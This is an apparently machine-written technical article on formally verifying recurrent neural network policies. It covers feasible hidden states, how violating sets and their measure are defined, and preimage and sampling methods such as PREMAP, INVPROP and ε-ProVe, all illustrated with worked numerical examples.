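# Verifying Neural Networks with Memory by Finding the Hidden States and Histories That Violate a Property

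## What changes when the network being verified has a memory?

Neural network verification mathematically proves how a trained neural network behaves on every input in a chosen set. A neural network is a function built from simple arithmetic steps, and training sets its many coefficients, called weights. Unlike testing, which checks only the inputs somebody tried, verification covers the whole set, which is usually infinite. Engineers want it most where a single wrong output could do serious harm, such as in aircraft and vehicles.

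Most work on neural network verification concerns feedforward networks, whose output depends only on the current input. A recurrent network also has a hidden state, a vector that carries information from earlier steps. It can therefore respond well or badly to the same input depending on what came before, so a proof about its behaviour must account for the histories that could have led to the current step.

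### Ordinary verification

*Algorithms for Verifying Deep Neural Networks* (Liu, Strong and colleagues, 2019) defines the ordinary problem in terms of a network N, a set X of inputs and a set Y of acceptable outputs. The claim to prove is that N(x) lies in Y for every x in X. A single counterexample, meaning an input in X whose output falls outside Y, refutes the claim.

A standard test case is ACAS Xu, a family of 45 small networks that issue turn advisories to aircraft in danger of colliding. Each network takes five numbers describing the aircraft's situation and scores five possible advisories, and the system issues the one with the lowest score. A property might forbid one advisory whenever all five inputs fall within given ranges.

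There are two main ways to settle such a claim. One is to search X for a counterexample with a solver for logical constraints. The other is to push the whole set X through the network, layer by layer, and compute bounds on the outputs. If every output within the bounds is acceptable, the property holds. The bounds are normally an over-approximation, which means they contain every output that X can produce and possibly others that it cannot. If the bounds are so wide that they include forbidden outputs no input in X produces, the verifier must split X into smaller pieces and try again, or give up.

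A verifier is sound if it never declares a faulty system safe, and complete if it always reaches the correct verdict instead of returning "unknown". Methods that rely on wide bounds alone are typically sound but incomplete. Achieving both takes a lot of computation, because verification is NP-hard even for feedforward networks, and the running time of exact methods can grow exponentially with the size of the network.

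Verification tools have become strong in practice. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track. The first attempts on ACAS Xu took from seconds to days per problem, and some never finished, whereas the 2026 competition allowed 116 seconds.

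A verifier can give wrong answers even if its method is sound. The competition's organisers counted 94 answers from the fourth-placed tool that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and one from the winner. A running network can also differ from the mathematical function that was verified. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, point out that computers round their results, so the order of operations matters. In one common number format, with rounding downwards, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 comes to 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 comes to 1. They built networks whose behaviour depends on such details of the machine, and every verifier they tested missed the difference. A sound proof covers the mathematical function but not necessarily the running network, whether or not the network has memory.

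### Recurrent networks and partial observability

Verification research has paid little attention to recurrent networks. Liu and colleagues left them out of their survey. *Tighter Truncated Rectangular Prism Approximation for RNN Robustness Verification* (2025) still describes them as less studied than feedforward networks, and Ladner and colleagues' overview of benchmark networks for 2026 includes fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks but no recurrent ones. The choice of what to verify matters more than the availability of software, since the developers of α,β-CROWN list recurrent networks among the architectures their method supports.

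At step t, a simple recurrent network computes

h_t = σ(W_x x_t + W_h h_{t−1} + b)

Here x_t is the current input and h_{t−1} is the hidden state from the previous step. W_x and W_h are weight matrices, b is a vector of constants, and σ is a nonlinear function that acts on each entry separately. A common choice for σ is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A last layer then computes the output, y_t = W_y h_t + b_y.

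The network uses the same weights at every step. Since h_{t−1} depends on x_{t−1} and h_{t−2}, and so on back to the start, the hidden state h_t depends on every input so far. It has a fixed length, so it is a compressed record of those inputs, and two different histories can produce the same hidden state. The widely used LSTM and GRU networks have a more complex update, but they also carry a vector from one step to the next.

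The networks considered here are policies, which are rules for choosing actions. Reinforcement learning trains a policy by letting an agent act in an environment and rewarding the results. The policy would not need a memory if the agent's observation always revealed the full state of the environment, but often the observation reveals only part of it, a condition called partial observability. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (2026) sets out the standard model, in which a function assigns an observation to each state of the environment and several states can share one observation. The policy can use only the current observation and the sequence of past observations and actions.

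A small navigation task shows why the sequence is useful. In *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, which introduces a sampling method called RNN-ProVe, Marzari and Marchesini (2026) trained agents to cross a square grid from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. Obstacles fill about a fifth of the cells. At each step the agent moves up, down, left or right, and it observes only the contents of the adjacent cells. Two cells in different parts of the grid can have identical surroundings, and a policy without memory has to treat them alike, even if the way to the goal leads down from one and right from the other. A recurrent policy can distinguish them by the route the agent took to reach them.

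Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, write such a policy as a function r that takes the current observation and the current hidden state and returns an action and the next hidden state:

r(o_t, h_t) = (a_t, h_{t+1})

Here h_t is the agent's memory, or hidden state, at the start of step t, before the current observation changes it. The network's inputs at step t are the current observation, which comes from the environment, and h_t, which the network's own earlier steps produced.

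### From a rule to the sign of a number

A verifier can check a rule such as "do not step into the obstacle" only after the rule is expressed numerically. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) gives the example of a navigating agent with an obstacle directly ahead. The policy computes three scores, y_0 for forward, y_1 for left and y_2 for right, and takes the action with the highest score. The agent avoids the obstacle if at least one turn scores higher than forward, that is, if max(y_1, y_2) > y_0.

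Moving everything to one side gives a single number, the margin:

margin = max(y_1, y_2) − y_0

A positive margin means the agent does not go forward. A margin of zero or less counts as a violation, including a tie, because a tie leaves open which action the agent takes. Suppose the scores are 1.2 for forward, 0.7 for left and 1.5 for right. The margin is 1.5 − 1.2 = 0.3, and the agent turns right. If the score for right drops to 0.9, the margin becomes −0.3, and the agent goes forward and hits the obstacle.

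An engineer can build the margin into the network. Liu and colleagues note that max(a, b) equals ReLU(a − b) + b, so the margin above is ReLU(y_1 − y_2) + y_2 − y_0. Ordinary networks already contain these operations, so the engineer can append the margin as extra layers, and the verifier then only has to check the sign of a single output. Rules that demand an action instead of forbidding one work similarly, but the demanded action must score higher than every other action, so the margin is the smallest of the differences between its score and theirs.

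For a recurrent policy, the scores and the margin f(h, o) depend on both the hidden state h and the observation o. The margin concerns only one choice at one moment, so an agent with a positive margin beside every obstacle could still wander in circles and never reach the goal.

### Robustness to changed inputs

The usual way to verify a recurrent network is robustness verification, where the problem is almost the same as for a feedforward network. One takes a particular sequence of inputs, allows each input to deviate by up to ε, and tries to prove that the output keeps the desired property under all such deviations.

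Marzari and Marchesini give an example small enough to do by hand. The network has one neuron, all its weights are 1, its constants are 0 and σ is ReLU. The input sequence is 1 and then 2, and ε is 1, so the first input may lie anywhere in [0, 2] and the second anywhere in [1, 3]. The hidden state starts at 0, and the property holds if the final output is positive. Passing whole intervals through the update gives

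h_1 = ReLU(0 + [0, 2]) = [0, 2]

h_2 = ReLU([0, 2] + [1, 3]) = [1, 5]

The output equals h_2, so it lies between 1 and 5 and can never reach zero. The network is therefore robust in the required sense. The bounds are exact because inputs of 0 and 1 give an output of 1, and inputs of 2 and 3 give 5.

Larger networks are harder to verify. *Robustness Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks with Abstraction Refinement* (Lin and Hong, 2026) studies classifiers that assign a label to a sequence, such as the pen strokes of a handwritten digit. Its bounds are loosest for neurons whose value before σ could be either negative or positive, and the recurrent connection carries the error into every later step. In an illustration with assumed numbers, the correct label's score is at least 0.18 and a rival's is at most 0.21, so the bounds can't prove that the correct label wins. Splitting one neuron's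 range at zero and bounding each half separately raises the correct label's minimum to 0.23 in one half and 0.27 in the other, and lowers the rival's maximum to 0.19 and 0.17, which proves that the correct label wins in both cases. If no useful split remains within the budget, the method returns "Unknown", though the network may well be robust.

This question makes sense for a classifier, because someone supplies the sequence and the danger is that noise or an attacker will alter it slightly. But an agent produces its own history by acting. The proof covers only ranges around one sequence that the analyst picked, so it leaves out histories in which the agent acted very differently. The inputs also vary independently within their ranges, although in a real environment the second observation depends on the action that followed the first, so the check may include sequences that could never happen.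 The proof in the one-neuron example rules out bad behavior from deviations of up to 1 in either input, starting from an empty memory, but it does not establish whether some other past would make the agent act badly now.

Marzari and colleagues describe most existing methods for reinforcement learning as memoryless in this sense. Two of the three also wrote RNN-ProVe, so they have a reason to emphasize the gap, but the competition's choice of networks supports their description. One exception is the method of Hosseini and colleagues, which follows the agent and environment forward together from their starting states and checks properties that extend over time.

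### Fixing the observation and varying the hidden state

The alternative is to fix the observation at a situation where a bad action is possible and vary the hidden state instead.

The one-neuron network shows how memory changes the calculation. When the second input is fixed at 2, the output is ReLU(h + 2), where h is the hidden state left by the first step. The output is zero, which violates the property, exactly when h is −2 or lower. But h is itself a ReLU output, so it is never negative, and no first input can cause a violation. Reaching this answer required knowing both which hidden states lead to a violation and which hidden states can occur.

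Both pieces are harder to find in the grid world. Suppose the agent started in the top-left corner and is now in the second cell of the second row, with an obstacle immediately to its right. It could have gone right and then down, or down and then right. Its four neighbouring cells are the same either way, so the observation o is the same. But the first route passes along the top edge of the grid and the second along the left edge, and the two histories leave different hidden states, h′ and h″. Training may have raised the score for a further step right whenever the last step went right, because that worked well along open rows. Then f(h′, o) might be 0.4, so the agent that came from above turns away from the obstacle, and f(h″, o) might be −0.1, so the agent that came from the left walks into it.

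A robustness proof around the first route would not reveal this, because with a small ε, no permitted deviation turns an observation at the top edge into one at the left edge. Test runs might also miss it. If the start is fixed, moves never fail and the policy always takes its highest-scoring action, the agent follows the same route every time. The second route becomes possible once something varies, such as an occasional random action or a move that slips, so which hidden states count as possible depends on what is allowed to vary.

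A hidden state is feasible if some history that can occur under the trained policy and its environment produces it. To verify a recurrent policy at an observation o, Marzari and Marchesini ask whether any feasible hidden state h gives f(h, o) ≤ 0. If one does, the policy violates the rule at o, and a history that leads to h is the counterexample.

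## What is the set of violating hidden states, and how is its size measured?

Marzari and Marchesini formalize the search for a harmful history as two problems. Both start from a trained recurrent policy f, a fixed observation o and a range H of hidden states, usually a box that sets lower and upper limits on each entry of the hidden state. H* is the subset of feasible hidden states in H.

In these symbols, the yes/no problem already described is

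violation ⇔ some h in H* has f(h, o) ≤ 0

The counting problem is to find out how large the set of such hidden states is. In symbols, the set is

Γ = {h in H* : f(h, o) ≤ 0}

and the answer is its volume, Vol(Γ). Volume means length if the hidden state has one entry, area if it has two, and so on. Marzari and Marchesini compare Vol(Γ) with Vol(H) and treat the ratio as the probability that the policy misbehaves. They want a size as well as a verdict because two policies can both violate the property, one after nearly every history and the other after very few.

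The counting problem began with feedforward networks. *The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) defines a network's violation rate as the fraction of inputs in a chosen range that violate a property. Because a continuous range holds infinitely many inputs, the paper counts points on a fine grid. In its small example, two inputs run from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.01, and 8,951 of the 10,201 grid points violate the property, a rate of 87.7%. The rate is also the probability that a grid point picked uniformly at random violates the property. This definition works for feedforward networks because the analyst chooses the range and can treat every input in it as possible, whereas the policy and its environment determine which hidden states can occur.

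Even the yes/no problem has no general solution if histories can be arbitrarily long. Bollig (2026), in *Verification of Neural Networks*, proves that no algorithm can decide, for every recurrent network with ReLU neurons in its memory, whether some input sequence brings the output to 1/2 or above. This is the yes/no problem when the environment can produce every sequence of observations and the margin is 1/2 minus the output. In the proof, the hidden state stores the probability that a randomly moving machine is in each of its finitely many states. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can always decide whether some input brings such a machine into a target state with at least a given probability. The proof assumes exact arithmetic and input sequences of unlimited length. If histories are limited to T steps and there are finitely many observations and actions, an analyst can in principle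 check every history.

### The violating region and the violating set

The violating region is the set of all hidden states in H with f(h, o) ≤ 0, whether or not they are feasible. It depends on the weights and the observation, so an analyst can study it without a model of the environment, but computing its exact volume is already intractable for large networks. The violating set Γ is the part of this region that lies in H*, the set of feasible hidden states, which the network alone does not determine.

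The region is a preimage, which is the set of all inputs that a function maps into a given set of outputs. Here the function maps h to f(h, o), and the set of outputs is the numbers less than or equal to zero. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, use the term "restricted preimage" when the inputs must also lie in a given box. In one of their examples, a network assigns each point of a square to one of four parking lots, and the restricted preimage of "lot 1" is the set of points in the square that the network assigns to lot 1.

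If the violating region is empty, the policy is safe at o in any environment. We can't conclude that the policy is unsafe from a nonempty region unless we also show that at least one hidden state in it is feasible.

The size of the region is also a poor guide to the size of the set. In the 4×4 version of their navigation task, Marzari and Marchesini found that 23.87% of hidden states drawn uniformly from H led to a collision. Among only those that a trained classifier judged feasible, the share was 1.42%. In the 8×8 version, the share fell from 21.24% to 13.37%. The 4×4 version had the larger region but a much smaller share of violations among hidden states judged feasible, so no fixed correction would convert one figure into the other.

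### A memory of three inputs

A one-number memory is small enough to work out completely. Each input x is 0 or 1, and the update is

h′ = h/2 + x/2

The memory starts at 0 and takes in three inputs, x_1, x_2 and x_3. Then a fourth observation o arrives, and the policy acts. Let the margin be f(h, o) = 0.6 − h for every o. The policy then violates the property when h is 0.6 or more. If H is the interval from 0 to 1, the violating region runs from 0.6 to 1 and takes up 40% of H.

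Applying the update three times gives

h = x_1/8 + x_2/4 + x_3/2

The latest input counts most, and each earlier one counts half as much as the one after it. There are eight histories:

| x_1, x_2, x_3 | h | Violation? | Probability if each x is 1 with probability 0.1 | Possible if two 1s never come in a row? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0 | no | 0.729 | yes |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.125 | no | 0.081 | yes |
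| 0, 1, 0 | 0.25 | no | 0.081 | yes |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.375 | no | 0.009 | no |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.5 | no | 0.081 | yes |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.625 | yes | 0.009 | yes |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.75 | yes | 0.009 | no |
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.875 | yes | 0.001 | no |

If every sequence can occur, the violating set contains 0.625, 0.75 and 0.875. That is three of the eight reachable values, or 37.5%.

Now suppose each input is 1 with probability 0.1, independently of the others. The same three hidden states violate the property, but they are rare because reaching any of them takes at least two 1s. The chance of a violation is 0.009 + 0.009 + 0.001 = 0.019, or 1.9%.

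If the world never produces two 1s in a row, five histories remain. Only 1, 0, 1 leads to a violation, so the share is 20%.

In the last case, the rule stays the same and the current observation o is 1. The input before it must have been 0, which leaves the hidden states 0, 0.125 and 0.25. None of them violates the property, so the answer to the yes/no problem changes from yes to no, even though the violating region is still 40% of H.

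### Which hidden states count as feasible

In the world without consecutive 1s, all five histories are possible when o is 0, but only three are possible when o is 1. So the policy can violate the property when o is 0 but not when o is 1, even though its margin does not depend on o. An analyst who computed the feasible hidden states once and reused them for every observation would report a violation at o = 1 that cannot happen.

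The violation rate can also depend on whether it is measured for an observation or for the environment's underlying state. Marzari and Marchesini define the problem for an observation, but their classifier predicts whether a hidden state is feasible in a particular environment state, such as one cell of the grid. Suppose ten hidden states are possible in one cell, one of them violating, and ninety others are possible in a second cell that produces the same observation, none of them violating. Counting hidden states equally, the violation rate is 10% in the first cell, 0% in the second and 1% for the observation they share. An engineer worried about one dangerous cell needs the rate for that cell.

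Feasibility also depends on the policy. Marzari and colleagues stress this in their survey and list the description of feasible histories as an open problem. In the one-number memory, h is at least 0.5 after an update exactly when the latest input was 1. Suppose a 1 means that an obstacle is ahead, the agent turns away whenever the updated h is at least 0.5, and the way is always clear after a turn. Then two 1s never come in a row, because the agent turns away after the first. If the agent stops turning away after further training, the other three histories can become possible and the violating set can grow from one hidden state to three, even if the margin and the violating region stay the same.

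### How the weighting changes the rate

The same violating set measures 37.5% when every history has equal weight and 1.9% when each history is weighted by how often it occurs. An operator who wants to predict failures needs the frequency-weighted figure. The equal-weight figure is more useful to someone who does not know how often each history will occur, or who worries that the frequencies will change after deployment.

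The gap remains when the environment has rules. In the world without consecutive 1s, let a 1 follow each 0 with probability 0.1, and let the first input also be 1 with probability 0.1. The sequence 1, 0, 1 then has probability 0.1 × 1 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%. If the current observation is 0, the probability rises to 1.1%, because a 0 always follows this sequence but follows sequences ending in 0 only 90% of the time. Weighting all allowed histories equally gives 20% for the same observation.

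In some research on feedforward networks, the weighting is part of the problem statement. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation*, start from a stated probability distribution over the inputs and compute guaranteed lower and upper limits on the probability of a safe output. *ProCerDCL* (2026) applies the same principle to compilers, the programs that translate a network into code for a particular machine, and estimates how often the translation changes a prediction. Each of its guarantees holds only for the chosen distribution, and even enlarging the radius around the same test input changes that distribution.

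Marzari and Marchesini treat the violating share of H's volume as the probability of misbehaviour, which is correct only if the policy's hidden states are spread evenly over H. The one-number memory's states are spread almost evenly when 0 and 1 are equally likely and the history is long. After ten inputs, 409 of the 1,024 reachable values violate the property, or 39.9%, which is close to the violating region's 40% share of the volume. When the probability of a 1 is 0.1, the share of volume is a poor estimate of the probability of misbehaviour.

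Counting histories can also give a different result from counting hidden states. Marzari and Marchesini use one symbol for both, which does no harm in the yes/no problem. Suppose, for example, that the memory only records whether a 1 has ever appeared, so that h′ is the larger of h and x. The eight histories then lead to only two hidden states, 0 and 1. State 1 violates the property, so 50% of the hidden states are violating, but seven of the eight histories (87.5%) lead to that state. If each input is 1 with probability 0.1, the chance of a violation is 27.1%.

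Even the violating region's share depends on the range of H and how we measure it. If H runs from −1 to 1, as a memory entry in a GRU network does, the region from 0.6 to 1 takes up 20% of the range instead of 40%. The share changes again if we count the numbers a computer can store instead of measuring length. The common single-precision format has about 1.07 billion numbers between 0 and 1, packed more densely near zero. Only 6.7 million of them, about 0.6%, are 0.6 or larger.

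### Why the volume is zero

Taken literally, the volume in the counting problem is always zero in the setting that Marzari and Marchesini study. This follows from only their finite sets of observations and actions, a deterministic update and a memory that starts from a fixed value, though they do not make this argument.

Let k be the number of possible observation-action pairs at each step. After t steps there are at most k^t histories. Each history produces exactly one hidden state, so at most k^t hidden states are feasible at that step. Random choices by the policy or the environment affect which history occurs, but they do not raise this limit. We can list every feasible hidden state by listing those for one step, then those for two, and so on. The set H* is therefore countable.

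Every countable set has zero volume. For any η > 0, the first hidden state in H* fits in a box of volume η/2, the second in a box of volume η/4, the third in a box of volume η/8, and so on. These boxes cover H*, and their total volume is at most η. Since η can be arbitrarily small, H* has zero volume. The violating set is part of H*, so Vol(Γ) is also zero.

A policy that violates the property after every possible history thus gets the same volume as one that never does. Dividing by Vol(H*) instead of Vol(H) does not help, because it gives 0/0. Zhang and colleagues avoid this in their own problem by defining proportions only for input sets with a volume above zero, which excludes H*. Marzari and Marchesini describe H* as a "lower-dimensional manifold", which is something like a curve or a surface inside a larger space. Such a set also has zero volume, but they keep volume in the definition.

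If observations were real-valued, H* would be uncountable but could still have zero volume. For example, with an ordinary ReLU or GRU update, three readings from a single sensor can produce at most a three-dimensional set of hidden states, which has zero volume when the memory has 16 entries.

Liang, Liu and colleagues (2024) met a similar problem in *Qualitative and Quantitative Model Checking Against Recurrent Neural Networks* when they measured the share of a recurrent network's possible outputs that satisfies a property. Those outputs can form a flat set inside a higher-dimensional space. If a verifier encloses the set in a shape of higher dimension and samples from that shape, the chance of hitting the set is zero, and the estimate becomes 0/0. They therefore keep the enclosing shape at the same dimension as the set and measure volume within that dimension, just as a line segment has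 no area but has a length. For a set of separate points, the equivalent of length is the number of points.

Adding the limits of endless histories may still leave a set with zero volume. In the world without consecutive 1s, the last ten inputs determine h to within 1/1,024. Only 144 of the 1,024 possible sequences of ten inputs obey the rule, so from the tenth step on, every hidden state lies in intervals that cover 14% of H. The last twenty inputs narrow this to 1.7%, and the percentage keeps falling towards zero as more inputs are considered. The limit is a fractal, a set with gaps at every scale. Its dimension is about 0.69, between a point's 0 and a line's 1.

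Such patterns also appear in larger networks. *Architectural Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tiño and Hammer, 2003) studies recurrent networks that have small initial weights and receive inputs from a source with finitely many states. Their hidden states form fractal clusters, and the unpredictability of the source limits the clusters' dimension. *Analyzing Echo-state Networks Using Fractal Dimension* (Mayer and Obst, 2022) likewise describes fractal patterns whose dimension is lower than the number of neurons.

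### What can replace the volume

One replacement is to count histories or hidden states. This requires a limit on the number of steps, because the items in an infinite list can't all have the same positive share of the total. The result can depend on the limit. For example, in the world without consecutive 1s, the share of violating histories is 1 in 5 after three inputs, 1 in 8 after four, 2 in 13 after five and 21 in 144 after ten.

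Another measure is the probability of a violation over the policy's runs, given that the agent is at o. This works for countable sets because a single hidden state can have a positive probability. It requires specifying how often each observation follows each history and how the policy picks its actions. With a fixed start and no randomness, there is only one run, so the probability at any step is 0 or 1.

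The last option is to thicken the set by treating hidden states close to a feasible one as feasible too. In the world without consecutive 1s, extending each of the five values upwards by 0.05 gives a thickened set of total length 0.25. The violating part has length 0.05, so its share is 20%, the same as the share found by counting. The violating part is only 5% of H, and that percentage shrinks towards zero as the extension does. The choice of denominator therefore matters a lot, including for RNN-ProVe's guarantee. Too large an extension also distorts the result. With an extension of 0.125, the interval that starts at 0.5 reaches past 0.6, and the violating share of the thickened set rises to 24% because it now includes hidden states that violate the property but can never occur.

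RNN-ProVe in effect uses a thickened set. In one run on the 4×4 grid, its classifier accepted 127,359 of a million hidden states drawn uniformly from H. The feasible hidden states form a countable set, and a uniform draw from a continuous range has zero probability of landing exactly on one of them, so the classifier must also accept states that only resemble feasible ones. How closely they must resemble them depends on how the classifier was trained, and no setting in the method controls this directly.

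## How can the violating region be computed for one observation?

Once an analyst fixes the observation, one step of a recurrent policy is an ordinary function of the hidden state. In the simple network described earlier, the observation enters only through the term W_x o + b, which becomes a constant vector c. If h is the hidden state at the start of the step, the scores are

y = W_y σ(W_h h + c) + b_y

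and the margin follows from the scores. This is a feedforward network with one hidden layer, and h is its input. A method that finds the inputs on which a feedforward network violates a property can therefore also find the hidden states on which a recurrent policy violates it.

Applying the methods below to hidden states is an inference, because researchers published them for the inputs of feedforward networks and none of the experiments described here searched a space of hidden states. The mathematics still applies, but the methods may run more slowly, because most of the experiments had between two and 22 inputs and a hidden state can have hundreds of entries. GRU and LSTM updates also multiply quantities that both depend on h, so methods that assume ReLU don't apply to them directly, and methods based on bounds need extra bounds for the products. Methods that only sample the network work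 without change.

### Counting by repeated splitting

The violation rate of 8,951 in 10,201 grid points came from an algorithm that Marzari and colleagues built on top of an ordinary verifier. Given a box of inputs, the algorithm first uses the verifier to check whether the box contains a violating point. If it doesn't, the box adds nothing to the count. Otherwise, the algorithm checks whether the box also contains a safe point. If there is none, every grid point in the box counts as a violation. If the box contains both kinds, the algorithm cuts it in half and repeats these checks on each half.

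The published total fits a run with three cuts. The first cut splits the square at 0.5 along the first input, and the right half has 51 × 101 = 5,151 grid points, all violating. The second cut splits the left half at 0.5 along the other input, and the upper part has 50 × 51 = 2,550 points, also all violating. The third cut divides the rest into two boxes of 25 × 50 = 1,250 points each, one entirely violating and the other safe. The violating boxes contain 5,151 + 2,550 + 1,250 = 8,951 points in total, and the verifier has to run 13 times.

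Few networks are this easy to handle. If the boundary between violating and safe points runs diagonally, the boxes along it still contain both kinds of points after each split, and the algorithm may have to split them down to single grid points. For networks with two inputs and 64 hidden neurons, the exact count took between 196 and 234 minutes. With five inputs, it did not finish in 24 hours.

CountingProVe, from the same paper, follows a single branch of this tree. It samples violating points in the box, cuts the box at their median so that about half lie on each side, and keeps one side at random. After s cuts, the box is small enough to count its violating points exactly, and the algorithm multiplies that count by 2^s to estimate the total. It then divides the estimate by 2^β, where β is a safety factor the analyst chooses. The algorithm repeats this t times and returns the smallest result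 as a lower bound on the violation rate.

The bound is valid even if the cuts are badly placed. Each cut keeps a violating point with probability 1/2, whichever side the point is on, so the point remains after s cuts with probability 2^−s. The scaled count therefore equals the true count when averaged over the random choices, and dividing by 2^β lowers that average to 2^−β times the true count. By Markov's inequality, a nonnegative random quantity exceeds c times its average with probability at most 1/c. So a single run overestimates the violation rate with probability at most 2^−β, and all t runs do so with probability at most 2^−βt. The experiments used β = 0.02 and t = 350, so this probability is at most 2^−7, or about 0.8%.

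Running the same algorithm on the safe points and subtracting the result from 1 gives an upper bound on the violation rate. Marzari and colleagues state the same confidence for the whole interval as for each bound, but either bound can be wrong without the other, so the chance of a wrong interval is up to 1.6%. For a network with ten inputs, CountingProVe computed an interval of 74.25% to 77.23% in five hours. For one of the ACAS Xu networks, it computed an interval of 2.35% to 5.22% in four hours.

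If only the size of the region matters, random sampling is much better. In *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees*, Marzari, Corsi and colleagues (2023) drew a million random inputs for the same ACAS Xu network and property in half a second, and 2.65% of them violated the property. By a standard bound on sampling error, the true rate is within 0.2 percentage points of that figure with probability above 99.9%. But sampling does not map the region, and a sample without violations does not prove that none exist. For a recurrent policy, the analyst needs to know where the region is to find out which of the violating hidden states are feasible.

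### Bounding the region from inside and outside

Preimage methods compute either an over-approximation, which contains the whole violating region, or an under-approximation, which lies entirely inside it. If no feasible hidden state lies in the over-approximation, the policy is safe at o. If some feasible hidden state lies in the under-approximation, the policy violates the property at o. For a single known hidden state, computing the margin is simpler. The approximations are useful when there are too many feasible states to check one by one and the analyst has only a set that bounds them.

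PREMAP computes both kinds of approximation as unions of polytopes, which are flat-sided shapes such as polygons. It replaces each nonlinear step in the network with straight lines above and below it. Suppose h is a single number between −1 and 1 and the margin is 0.5 − ReLU(h), so the violating region runs from 0.5 to 1. For all h between −1 and 1, ReLU(h) lies on or below the line (h + 1)/2, and on or above the line ah for any slope a between 0 and 1.

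A violation requires ReLU(h) ≥ 0.5, so it also requires (h + 1)/2 ≥ 0.5, which means h ≥ 0. The over-approximation is therefore the interval from 0 to 1, twice as long as the true region. For the under-approximation, ah ≥ 0.5 guarantees a violation. This gives the whole region when a = 1 but only the point h = 1 when a = 0.5. PREMAP tunes such slopes automatically to make the under-approximation as large as possible and the over-approximation as small as possible. It can also cut the range at h = 0, which makes both approximations exact because ReLU is a straight line on each half.

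In a larger network, PREMAP picks the piece where it estimates the largest gap between the approximation and the true region. It splits that piece either along one input or at the point where one neuron switches from zero to positive, then computes new polytopes for the two parts. Random samples guide these choices, but the polytopes are valid whatever the samples, because they are computed from the bounding lines. *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks* (Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska, 2023) introduced an earlier version that focused on under-approximations, because these can prove that at least a given share of a box has a property.

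Approximating the region is much faster than computing it exactly. On nine small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft, an exact method took an average of 6,363 seconds and needed 131 polytopes. Zhang and colleagues report that PREMAP covered 90.8% of the region in 10.8 seconds with 15 polytopes.

They also tested PREMAP on two standard control tasks. In cart-pole, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole balanced, and PREMAP took 12.1 seconds to prove that the network pushes left in at least 90% of a chosen box of situations. In lunar lander, it took 429.5 seconds to prove that the network fires the main engine in at least 90% of a box. These percentages are shares of the box, not of the preimage. For covering the preimage itself, Zhang and colleagues set a target of 75%, which PREMAP reached on their largest boxes in 30.6 seconds for cart-pole and 76.2 seconds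 for lunar lander. For a recurrent policy, a proof that the margin is positive on 90% of H would limit the violating region to 10% of H, but all the feasible hidden states could still lie in that 10%.

INVPROP, which Kotha and colleagues published in 2023, tightens over-approximations by using the condition on the output to narrow the range of each neuron. In the one-number example, a first pass shows that a violation requires h ≥ 0. Between 0 and 1, ReLU is a straight line, so a second pass gives h ≥ 0.5 without any cut. In Zhang and colleagues' comparison on a task with two inputs, INVPROP was slightly faster than PREMAP, and its over-approximation exceeded the true region by 5.9% on average, against 8.1% for PREMAP. On a cart-pole controller, INVPROP's excess was 11.9% against 24.2%, but it took 225 seconds instead of 5.8. The computation INVPROP needs grows with the square of the number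 of layers, which should matter little for a recurrent policy because one step usually has only a few layers.

It is uncertain how well either method would handle a real memory. PREMAP has worked on images with 784 inputs, but mostly when each pixel could change only a little, whereas H covers the full range of every entry. The nearest comparison is a test in which a 4 × 4 patch at the centre of an image could take any values, which is like a memory with 16 entries. PREMAP covered an estimated 42.7% of the region in 514 seconds, short of its 75% target. That network had six hidden layers, so a single recurrent step might be easier.

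### Labelling boxes by sampling

*Enumerating Safe Regions* introduces ε-ProVe, which uses random samples instead of guaranteed bounds. The method draws n points in a box and computes the margin at each. If no margin is negative, it labels the box safe, and if all are negative, it labels the box unsafe. Otherwise it splits the box in two and does the same for each part, until the boxes reach a minimum side length ε.

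The number of samples follows from a short calculation. Let R be the share of a box that must be safe, say 0.995. If less than that share is safe, each random point is safe with probability below R, and all n points are safe with probability below R^n. To keep this below 0.001 for one box, n must be at least 1,379. With m boxes, all the labels have to be right together. If α is the desired overall confidence, the condition is

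(1 − R^n)^m ≥ α

and solving for n gives

n ≥ log_R(1 − α^(1/m))

For R = 0.995, α = 0.999 and m = 1,000, the term 1 − α^(1/m) is about 0.0000010005. Its logarithm to base 0.995 is 2,756.1, so each box needs 2,757 samples. Ten times as many boxes would add only about 460 samples per box. The number of inputs does not appear in the formula, but the number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of inputs.

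For one network with two inputs, ε-ProVe took 0.4 seconds to find 335 safe boxes covering 78.5% of the input square. An exact count took 234 minutes and found that 79.1% of the square was safe. For a network with 22 inputs, ε-ProVe took about a minute to find boxes covering 64.7% of the space, while sampling estimated that 67.6% was safe. Marzari and colleagues also ran an exact counter on all 252 boxes that ε-ProVe had returned for another small network. Only two contained violations, which filled less than 0.05% of either box, below the permitted 0.5%.

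ε-ProVe's second guarantee is that it finds at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of the safe region, where d is the number of inputs, if the region can be divided into boxes with sides of at least kε. This fraction shrinks quickly as d grows. With k = 10, it is 64% for two inputs and only 2.8% for a memory with 16 entries. The guarantee also requires R > 1 − ε^d, which the experiments do not seem to meet. They allowed up to 18 cuts, and if each cut halves a box, the smallest boxes have 2^−18 of the original volume. R would then have to exceed 0.999996, but the experiments used 0.995.

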